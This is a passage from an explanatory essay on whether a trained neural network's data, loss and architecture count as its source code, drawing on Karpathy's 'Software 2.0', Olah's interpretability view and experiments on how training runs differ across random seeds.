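# Software 2.0: are training data and loss a neural network's real source code?

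## What is Software 2.0, and what could count as its source code?

Software 2.0 is a name for computer programs that are produced by training instead of written by hand. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI and worked on Tesla's driver-assistance system, brought the phrase into use with a 2017 essay of that title. The essay is about neural networks, which are programs made up mostly of numbers. People choose the layout of the calculation and collect examples of what they want, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to the examples. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives "software 2.0" as another name for its own subject, the training of programs by gradient-based optimisation.

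Karpathy also argued that this way of making software has its own source code and its own compiler. This matters in practice because people ask for source code when they want to check a program, repair it, or find out why it did something odd. With a neural network, it is much less obvious what they should ask for.

### A program with one number in it

Suppose someone wants a program that turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4. They choose the formula y = w·x and leave w blank. The formula is the architecture, and w is a weight (also called a parameter), a number inside the network that training sets and that determines what the network computes. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are the training data.

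They also need a measure of how wrong any given w is. That measure is the loss, and here it is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weight to lower the loss. The usual choice is gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss at the current w, here 5(w − 2), and moves w slightly downhill. With a step size of 0.1, each step subtracts 0.1 × 5(w − 2) from w, which halves the distance between w and 2.

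| Step | w | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

The weight approaches 2, so the finished program doubles its input. The 2 follows from the pairs, the form y = w·x, the loss and the procedure, though nobody wrote it into the program. Changing any of these can change the result. With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same procedure ends at 3. With the original pairs but a step size of 0.4, w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. The choice of loss matters when the examples disagree. If three examples all have the input 1 but have the outputs 2, 2 and 8, minimizing squared error gives w = 4, the mean output, while minimizing the sum of absolute errors gives w = 2, the median.

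The architecture also matters, because it rules out other formulas that fit the same data. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit both y = 2x and y = x² − x + 2, but at x = 3 the first gives 6 and the second gives 8. Only the restriction to y = w·x rules out the second formula.

A full training recipe therefore includes the data, the loss, the architecture, the optimiser's settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data in one run. Large networks work in the same way, with many more blanks. They pass the input through layers of simple operations, and the intermediate values they compute for an input are called activations. For a network that sorts inputs into categories, the output is a set of probabilities, which the loss compares with the right answer, as *Neural Software Analysis* (2020) describes.

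### Source code, compiler, binary

In ordinary software, the text people write is separate from what the machine runs. A programmer writes source code, such as a function containing the line "return 2 * x", in a language designed for human readers. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a sequence of instructions for a particular kind of processor. The translation preserves what the program does but discards much of what helps a reader, such as comments and variable names. Someone who has only the binary can try to reverse engineer it, partly by decompiling it, which means turning the machine instructions back into readable code. This is slow, so programmers who have the source code fix faults there and compile again.

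### Two answers in one essay

Karpathy distinguishes the two kinds of software by the language the program is written in. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. Software 2.0 is written in a "much more abstract, human unfriendly language, such as the weights of a neural network", according to the lecture notes in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019). A person specifies a region of possible programs, and the optimiser searches it. The search works because the region is continuous, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the program, which gives the optimiser a slope to follow. In the example above, the region contains one program for each value of w, and gradient descent moves w to 2. On this account, the weights are the code and the optimiser writes it. *Wasted large language models* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of these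 systems, still presents Karpathy's idea this way, with the computer's instructions encoded as weights.

Karpathy explains the analogy later in the essay, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2022) quoted on his weblog. The source code "most often" consists of "the dataset that defines the desirable behavior" and an architecture that gives a rough skeleton with the details left blank. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network. Karpathy adds that architectures and training systems were becoming commodities, so most development work had become collecting and cleaning labelled data. In the lecture notes, "2.0 programmers" label data, while 1.0 programmers maintain the infrastructure around the dataset.

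A network could be "written in weights" and still be a compiled product, since a binary is also written in a language, machine code. But the two accounts disagree about which object is the source. For the doubling program, the source is w = 2 in the first account and the two pairs together with y = w·x in the second. A company that publishes only its weights has therefore released its source code under the first account but only a binary under the second. The author is the optimiser in the first account and the people who labelled the data in the second, and someone fixing a bug would edit different files depending on which account is right.

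Karpathy's list also leaves out the loss. This was natural in 2017, because most people who trained networks to label pictures used much the same loss and specified what they wanted mostly through the dataset.

Karpathy conceded in the essay that networks can "silently fail", for example by taking on biases from training data too large for anyone to examine properly. Within weeks, the data scientist Vicki Boykis (2017) objected that the best way to understand software is to know how its makers wrote it and to have the source code, so that one can change it. Having millions of labelled examples technically meets her standard, but by Karpathy's own admission it may not bring understanding.

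### What "data and loss" covers now

In 2017, a labelled dataset was typically a set of pictures, each with a word attached. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment of ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever comes next in it.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model further. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a simple program that runs a test, or another model. The score is called the reward, and it plays the role that the loss plays in the doubling example. The task, its grader and whatever the model can act on together form an environment.

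Karpathy has adjusted his account accordingly. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) describes programming as specifying objectives, such as classification accuracy or reward functions, and then searching program space by gradient descent. He says an environment must make it possible to start a new attempt, run fast enough to allow a great many attempts, and reward each one automatically. He concludes, as a rule of thumb, that Software 1.0 automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 automates what they can verify. A month later, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) excerpted, he called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the new major stage of training and noted that models trained this way develop problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning to people.

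That observation weakens the compiler analogy. A grader that checks the answer to a mathematics problem contains no strategy for solving it. During training, the model generates the attempts that the optimiser works on. Part of the training data therefore does not exist until training is under way, whereas an ordinary compiler does not write any of its own input.

Karpathy has elsewhere given the weights different roles. In his June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, people tune datasets and run an optimiser that creates the parameters, much as in the compiling passage of 2017. Yet he also compares Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models, with GitHub, where programmers keep source code. In this comparison the weights take the place of source code. Fine-tuning a published image generator, which means training it further on a small dataset of your own, counts as a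 "git commit", the programmer's term for a recorded edit to source code.

At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia in April 2026, he gave the weights yet another role. In the transcript he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model had tidied up, Software 2.0 programming means "arranging datasets, objectives, and neural network architectures", a description that now lists objectives separately. He then describes Software 3.0, in which people program a language model by prompting it, and the model is the interpreter that carries out the prompt. The trained network, weights included, is now the machine that runs the program. A prompt may well be the source code of what the model does in response, but we still have to ask where the model's weights came from.

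### Olah's version: a binary without a source

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came to the analogy from the finished network. His field is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights and activations what computation it carries out. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matched the parts up like this:

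| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters (weights) |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a processor and runs instructions in its own format. For the doubling program, the machine is "multiply the input by the stored number" and the binary is the stored 2. Olah agrees with Karpathy's compiling passage that the weights are a binary, but he counts the architecture as part of the machine, while Karpathy counts it as part of the source. Olah's table has no row for source code.

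Olah takes the analogy seriously because a program's code and a network's weights are both finite descriptions of what the system does on every input. Nobody could understand a program or a network by trying every input, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Reverse engineers can study a program's code instead. Studying a network's weights in the same way requires knowing what the quantities they connect stand for. Olah's example is y = x + 5, which means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y are. A reverse engineer has to divide the memory into separate variables and work out what each one means, and Olah expects interpretability to have to do the same with activations.

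In a talk the following February, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that neural networks have no counterpart to source code. Software engineers write down goals or a design document, then write source code, and then compile it. With a neural network, they start with a training objective, which plays the part of the goals, and turn it directly into parameters. "There was never anything like source code in the middle," he said, and mechanistic interpretability aims to turn the parameters into something like it. Olah therefore treats what Karpathy calls source code as part of the planning, since a training set specifies the desired outputs but not how to compute them.

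Some ordinary languages also leave the "how" to the machine. A SQL query specifies which rows someone wants and the database works out the steps, yet programmers call the query source code. Training data and a loss could be source code in that sense. But a query determines the exact result for any contents of the database, whereas two pairs of numbers used as training data don't determine what the output should be for 3. Olah's objection is strongest when the training data leave many outputs unspecified.

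Olah does think that people can recover something like a source. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, his team found neurons that respond to curves, worked out how earlier neurons feed into them, and used that understanding to rebuild the circuit by hand. A circuit is a part of a network, with its connections, that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. The same network has a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below. Much of the rest is harder to understand because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah's favoured explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Small artificial networks clearly do this, with as many as five features packed into a two-dimensional space. He guessed that any interesting real network would be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux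 kernel, the very large program at the core of the Linux operating system.

### Networks that somebody did write

*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on interpretability, tries to combine Karpathy's view with Olah's. It describes learning as "a compiler whose source is data" and says that this source never existed as text. The second claim needs qualifying, because most of a language model's pretraining data is text, although no text ever set out the procedure the model learns. The essay also says that no one can write weights by hand, and that nothing suggests anyone ever will.

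By November 2026 that was no longer a safe claim, at least if "anyone" includes language models. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, could write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's networks for the arcade game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, compared with 517 in the MIT report.

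The network from the MIT report does not look like the product of training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its first layer uses only six units. Two register the ball's direction, and four work out where the ball will come down after bouncing off the walls. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. Goworek and colleagues then gave the weights and the rules of the game to two language models, which could analyse the numbers but not run the network, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

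So a network can have a source in the everyday sense, a plan that came before the weights, and decompiling can recover that plan. This works less well when nobody has a plan. When asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra produced networks that averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gave 96.7%.

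Reading trained weights is harder as well. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, could identify the dataset a small image classifier was trained on from its full weights. The model answered CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, both for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for networks trained on pictures of fast food. Both results come from quick, early studies of very small networks, but they suggest that whether a network has a source to recover depends on how its weights were produced, and nearly every network in use got its weights from training.

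### Three candidates, four tests

That leaves three candidates for the source code of a trained network. The first is the training recipe, which updates Karpathy's comparison of training to compiling. The recipe includes labelled data, the architecture, the optimiser's settings and the seed, and now also pretraining text, reward functions, graders and environments. People write or collect most of it, then run it to produce the network. The second is the weights. Together with the architecture, they fully specify what the network computes, and they are what people download, run and adapt. The third option is that there is no source code. On Olah's account, training skips the stage at which source code would exist, so an interpretability researcher who produces a readable program from the weights is writing it for the first time.

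Four things people expect of source code can help decide between the candidates. One is that source code determines the program, so anyone who has it, along with the compiler and its settings, can produce a binary that does the same thing. The doubling recipe meets this expectation, since w ends at 2 whatever value it starts from.

Source code is also readable, meaning a competent person can learn from it what the program will do, including on inputs nobody has tried. A reader can guess at a glance, from either the two pairs or w = 2, that the program doubles its input.

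Faults in a trained network can be traced back to its training data. If someone mistypes the second pair as (2, 5), training ends with a weight of 2.4, and deleting that pair and retraining brings it back to 2. For large models, researchers try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, using a family of methods called data attribution.

Finally, source code is what people edit, and free-software licences define it as the preferred form for making changes. To get a program that triples, one can replace the training pairs and train again, or overwrite the 2 with a 3. In a network with millions of weights, nobody knows offhand which ones to overwrite, but here too there is now an option that the 2017 essay did not include. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, had a language model write short programs that read a trained network's weights and compute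 new ones, with no further training. One of these programs changed 257 weights in a network that translates simple commands into actions. The word "jump" had appeared in training only on its own, and the network got every longer command containing it wrong. After the edit, it got 99.8% of them right.

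## Does training turn data into a network the way a compiler turns source code into a program?

A compiler is correct if the binary does what the source code specifies for every input. Otherwise, the compiler has a lot of freedom. Two compilers may order the same program's instructions differently, so their binaries don't match byte for byte. Some compilers even change the algorithm, replacing a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives the same sum.

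Trained networks can agree or differ at the same three levels: the exact weights, the algorithm those weights carry out, and the behaviour, meaning the output for every possible input. Compiling only has to preserve behaviour, so the comparison still holds if two training runs on the same data produce different weights, or even different algorithms, as long as both networks behave alike. The doubling program always reached the same weight, but it had only one, and its two examples fully determined that weight's value.

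### Examples as a partial specification

A test suite is a list of inputs paired with the outputs a programmer wants. A test for a sorting program might require that 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3. A program that sorts correctly passes, but so does one that only stores the expected outputs for the tests. The tests are therefore a partial specification, because they rule out many programs without singling one out. On this argument, the dataset that Karpathy called source code is a test suite, and the optimiser searches for a program that passes it. The loss gives partial credit for near misses, but it still measures performance only on the examples. In language model pretraining, the same opening words can continue in several ways, so the examples specify roughly how often each continuation should come up instead of a single right answer.

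Trained networks do well on examples they have never seen, and developers routinely check this by holding back part of their data and testing the finished network on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this test as a kind of contract about future performance. The contract is weaker than a compiler's because it covers only the network's average performance on new inputs of the same kind as the training data. It doesn't cover the result for any particular input, or performance on inputs of another kind.

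Ordinary programming languages also leave some behavior open. The C standard lets the compiler choose the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, and it puts no limits on what happens when signed integer arithmetic overflows. Two correct compilers can therefore turn the same C program into binaries that behave differently. But a C programmer can look up these cases in the standard and write code that avoids them. No document lists the inputs for which a training set leaves the network's output open, and these usually far outnumber the training examples.

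### Two weights and one example

A network with two weights is enough to show what happens in the gaps. Take the architecture y = w1·a + w2·b, and suppose that a and b are both 1 in every training example and that the right answer is always 1. The loss is

L = ½(w1 + w2 − 1)²

and it is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) all fit perfectly.

To see where gradient descent ends up, look at the slopes. The slope of the loss is w1 + w2 − 1 for both weights, so every step moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference d = w1 − w2 never changes. Training stops when the sum is 1, which means that it ends at

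w1 = (1 + d)/2, w2 = (1 − d)/2.

Training that starts at (0, 0), where the difference is 0, ends at (0.5, 0.5). Training that starts at (1, −1), where the difference is 2, ends at (1.5, −0.5).

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for a = 1, b = 1 | Output for a = 1, b = 0 | Output for a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

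The two networks give the same outputs on the training data and on any held-out data where a and b are both 1, but different outputs when a is 1 and b is 0. Adding any number of examples where both are 1 would not determine the weights, but adding one example with a = 1 and b = 0 would, because it fixes w1 and leaves only one possible w2.

Someone defending the compiler comparison can reply that the architecture and the optimiser supply whatever the data leaves open, and in this example they can. If the architecture were y = w1·a, training would end at w1 = 1 and the output for a = 1, b = 0 would be 1. If every run started from (0, 0), gradient descent would always end at the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, a property that D'Amour and colleagues use in analysing a larger model. Weight decay, a common optimiser setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero, removes the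 influence of the starting weights. The difference between w1 and w2 then shrinks at every step, and with a decay strength of 0.01 both runs end at about (0.4975, 0.4975).

So the full recipe does determine the program, at least when the arithmetic is exact. But the output is 1.5 instead of 0.5 because of the starting weights, which in a real network come from the random seed. Nobody picks a seed for the behaviour it produces, so if the seed affects behaviour, part of the source code is an arbitrary number.

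Researchers can test the comparison with a compiler by training many networks from the same recipe with different seeds. If the networks behave alike even on unusual inputs, then the data, architecture and other optimiser settings are enough to determine that behaviour, and the seed matters as little as a compiler's choice of instruction order.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known check of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

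On held-out MNLI pairs, the networks behaved similarly. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 networks got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the two sentences share the same words will answer that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone choosing among the 100 networks by MNLI score could not have told how well their choice would do on these pairs.

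HANS includes passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Each of the 100 networks judged between 0% and 4% of such pairs correctly, so the recipe reliably produced the mistake. In programming terms, this looks like an ordinary bug in the source, while the swapped subjects and objects look like a case the source never covered.

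D'Amour and colleagues drew the same distinction. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. If the training data favors one wrong rule, every run should go wrong in the same way, but if the data fits several rules equally well, runs should differ. The researchers looked for this variation between runs in several fields, beginning with an epidemic model that has only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. As with the two weights, the answer the fitting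 procedure reaches depends on the starting guess. In their simulations, some forecasts that matched the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

They also trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in odd positions and settings, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 points, but two runs gave different answers for about half of the pictures. Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because the average run was right on only a quarter of the pictures and two runs can be wrong in different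 ways.

McCoy and colleagues had guessed that their networks would vary even more if the pretraining of BERT were also repeated. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made this possible to test in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining BERT 25 times on the same data. In one test, they trained a system on top of each BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was steady, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2. But the correlation between each system's tendency to link women with certain occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.1 for some pretraining runs to 0.7 for others. A company that had pretrained BERT only once might have attributed its result to the data, although another run on the same data could have given a very different one.

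Sellam and colleagues then continued pretraining each model on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and it fell for most of the individual seeds. The change to the data had the intended effect on average, but the correlations for individual seeds still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. It seems better to think of a recipe without its seed as specifying a probability distribution over networks. Editing the data shifts the distribution, and the seed determines which network is drawn from it.

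### From BERT to newer models

These experiments are now five to seven years old, and BERT is tiny next to current language models. Scale might remove the problem, because larger datasets leave fewer gaps, but in an early comparison the larger model varied more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase-detection task. The standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some of this spread depends on which questions happen to be in the test set. With that part removed, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so only the smaller model's runs were nearly equivalent on data like the training data.

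*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) better explains the effect of scale. The researchers trained small networks from hundreds of seeds at each of several sizes. One task was adding numbers, with training examples of up to 35 digits and a test at 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. Most people train only one network at each size, so they could see a sudden jump in ability even though the chance of success rose steadily.

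Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in grammar. To turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A learner might wrongly conclude that the first auxiliary moves, which gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" They made sure that every question in the training data fitted both rules, and varied the share of other sentences whose structure favours the correct rule. At a 90% share, most of the 80 runs with six-layer networks applied the correct rule every time, and some applied the wrong rule every time. The wrong rule still appeared at 100%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently.

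For a larger model, the cost of pretraining made hundreds of runs impossible. They took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. In the version with half a billion weights, the outcome depended on how many questions the mixture contained:

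| Share of multiple-choice questions in training | Outcome across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy, because they did not learn the answer format |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% (the level of guessing) or better |
| Over 20% | All runs around the level of guessing or better |

The version with 1.5 billion weights reached the last of these outcomes with only 10% questions in the mixture. This is the best experimental support for the reply that a good enough recipe fills its own gaps, since more relevant data and a bigger network both made the runs agree. But the 80 runs shared nearly all their starting weights, so they were much more alike than independent pretraining runs would be. The larger model's runs also still fell into separate clusters by their loss on the questions, even where their accuracies looked the same. A bigger network may therefore close one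 gap but still have others on harder tasks.

### What the architecture and optimiser add

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the contribution of the architecture and optimiser more directly. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label a string of brackets "true" if it was properly nested, such as "(())", and "false" if it had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A simpler rule, checking only whether the two numbers are equal, gives the same labels. The million training strings included none on which the rules disagree, such as ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't nested.

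The 270 networks covered 18 settings, which combined one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. An attention head determines which earlier parts of the input the network draws on. Each setting had 15 runs, which combined five sets of starting weights with three orders of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but their results on strings such as ")(" fell into clusters.

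Depth and weight decay had the most effect on which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two-layer and three-layer networks could learn either nesting or counting, and the two-layer networks leaned towards nesting more often. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. The random seed also affected which rule the two-layer and three-layer networks learned.

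Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, counting any string that began with an opening bracket as true. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the network later learned to suppress it on the kind of string it was training on.

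The reply about architecture and optimiser is therefore right that these parts of the recipe narrow down the rule. But a developer couldn't have read the result off the recipe, because the same setting favoured one rule at two layers and the other at three. This is awkward for anyone who wants the recipe to be source code. Changing the optimisation level in an ordinary compiler makes a program faster or smaller. It would be a serious fault if it changed the program's meaning depending on how many functions the program had.

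### Where separate runs agree

There is also good evidence that training runs with different random seeds give similar results. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, so that each of five model sizes has ten seeds. Task performance, internal representations and the way the weights changed during training were largely stable across seeds. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the ordinary training loss of 80 runs had a distribution with a single smooth peak, while scores on particular skills fell into two groups. Developers of large models depend on this regularity when they use scaling laws, which predict the final loss from a model's size and computing budget, to plan expensive training runs and notice when one is going wrong.

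These results are compatible with the ones from BERT. The training data is dense for most tokens of ordinary text, and there it determines what the network predicts. Runs differ on inputs where the data doesn't settle the answer, which make up a tiny share of the loss but may include the cases that worry people most. There is less evidence on either side of this question for frontier models than for small ones, because few organisations could afford to pretrain a very large model ten times to compare the results.

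In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should study training instead of treating finished models as fixed objects, and they review comparisons of the algorithms inside networks. The study they discuss most, by Tigges and colleagues (2024), followed circuits in language models across checkpoints and model sizes. The overall mechanism stayed the same, but the neurons involved kept changing. This supports the view that data and loss push networks towards common solutions. But the study compared checkpoints and sizes, so it does not by itself show whether networks trained from other seeds would share the mechanism. In another study in the review, the layers containing the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses varied from seed to seed.

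Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one run, and that explanations should work at a level that stays the same across runs. That seems right where such a level exists, but it doesn't always exist. Two networks can learn different algorithms for the same arithmetic task, such as modular addition. Among the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained, attention heads that tracked nesting errors came in two main types. When the researchers forced all the heads in a network to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, and networks with the other type got better. Networks that followed the same rule thus contained similar-looking parts with opposite effects.

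The evidence on shared neurons is mixed too. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other versions that responded consistently to the same inputs. Many of these neurons had a clear meaning, so the interpretable parts of a network may be more likely than the rest to recur across training runs. The networks could still share an algorithm despite this low overlap, since a network can spread the same information over different sets of neurons.

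Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues checked whether items that sit close together inside one also sit close together inside the other. Better language models matched vision models more closely, although the score was still only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match.

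Later tests of the hypothesis have given mixed results. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated the internal text representations of one model into those of another without any paired examples, which would be hard if the two had little structure in common. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that some standard similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Even if a strong form of the hypothesis were true, that would not make two training runs equivalent, because two networks can both place "doctor" near "nurse" and still give different answers about who visited whom.

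### Getting the same weights twice

Training runs from different seeds almost never produce exactly the same weights, though this level of agreement matters least for the comparison with compilers. Some of the difference is superficial, since reordering the 512 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. But some of it is deeper. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues studied the 100 BERTs and found that the networks that coped with swapped words and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region where one can move between sets of weights without passing through much higher loss. Networks can also behave differently without such a barrier between them, as in the two-weight example, where all the perfect fits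 lie on one line with zero loss.

Running the recipe again with the same seed often gives different weights because of the hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of the starting weights can be enough for training to end at very different weights. Common machine-learning libraries have settings that force a fixed order, but these usually slow training and don't guarantee the same results on different models of processor. To get exact matches across processors, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained in higher precision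 than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded the direction of rounding wherever small hardware differences could have changed it. With this record, they reproduced training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, for ResNet-50 and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Their aim was to let an outsider confirm that a company had trained a model in the way it claimed. An exact copy of a run is good for that purpose, but it also copies the seed's arbitrary choices without making them easier to justify.

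Often the training recipe is incomplete. When Sellam and colleagues tried to repeat the training of BERT, they had Google's published code, but the exact text Google had used was no longer available. They used a more recent collection that other researchers had put together by the same method. They tried two lengths of training, but neither reproduced the original model exactly. On most benchmarks, the original scored within the range of their 25 models, but it beat all 25 on a test of recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a test of reading comprehension.

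## Can a network's algorithm be worked out from its data and loss, without opening it?

For a handful of small networks, researchers have worked out all or most of the trained network's algorithm from its data, loss and architecture, opening the network only to check. This is like reading a sorting function and explaining how it sorts without running it, which a programmer can usually do.

### A network with an exact solution

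Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of a simple case, a linear network with one hidden layer. This network multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by a second. A single combined table could do the same job, but having two changes how training goes, because the slope of the loss for each weight depends on the weights in the other table.

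Their calculation starts from a summary of the data that records how strongly each input goes with each output. Suppose there are two training examples: the input (1, 0) should give (2, 1), and the input (0, 1) should give (1, 2). The summary is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 2 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any such table into independent patterns, which Saxe and colleagues call modes. This table has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1. In the stronger mode, both inputs raise both outputs equally. In the weaker mode, each input raises its own output and lowers the other.

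Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, as they are here, and that the starting weights already line up with the modes and are equally strong in both layers. Each mode then grows independently of the others. If u is the strength the network has given a mode so far (the product of that mode's weights in the two layers), then

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0)

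where s is the mode's strength in the data, u0 is the starting value of u, and τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the optimiser's steps get smaller. If u0 is 0.01, the network has half learned the mode of strength 3 at about 0.95τ and the mode of strength 1 at about 2.3τ.

| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.01, 0.00) |
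| τ | 1.72 | 0.07 | (0.90, 0.83) |
| 1.5τ | 2.89 | 0.17 | (1.53, 1.36) |
| 2τ | 2.99 | 0.36 | (1.67, 1.32) |
| 4τ | 3.00 | 0.97 | (1.98, 1.02) |

At 1.5τ the network gives nearly the same output for both inputs, because it has learned what the two examples share but not yet what distinguishes them. With only one hidden neuron, it would never learn the difference, because it could learn only one mode. The only stable outcome is the strongest mode, so the output would settle at (1.5, 1.5) for both inputs. All of this follows from the data summary, the architecture and the size of the starting weights.

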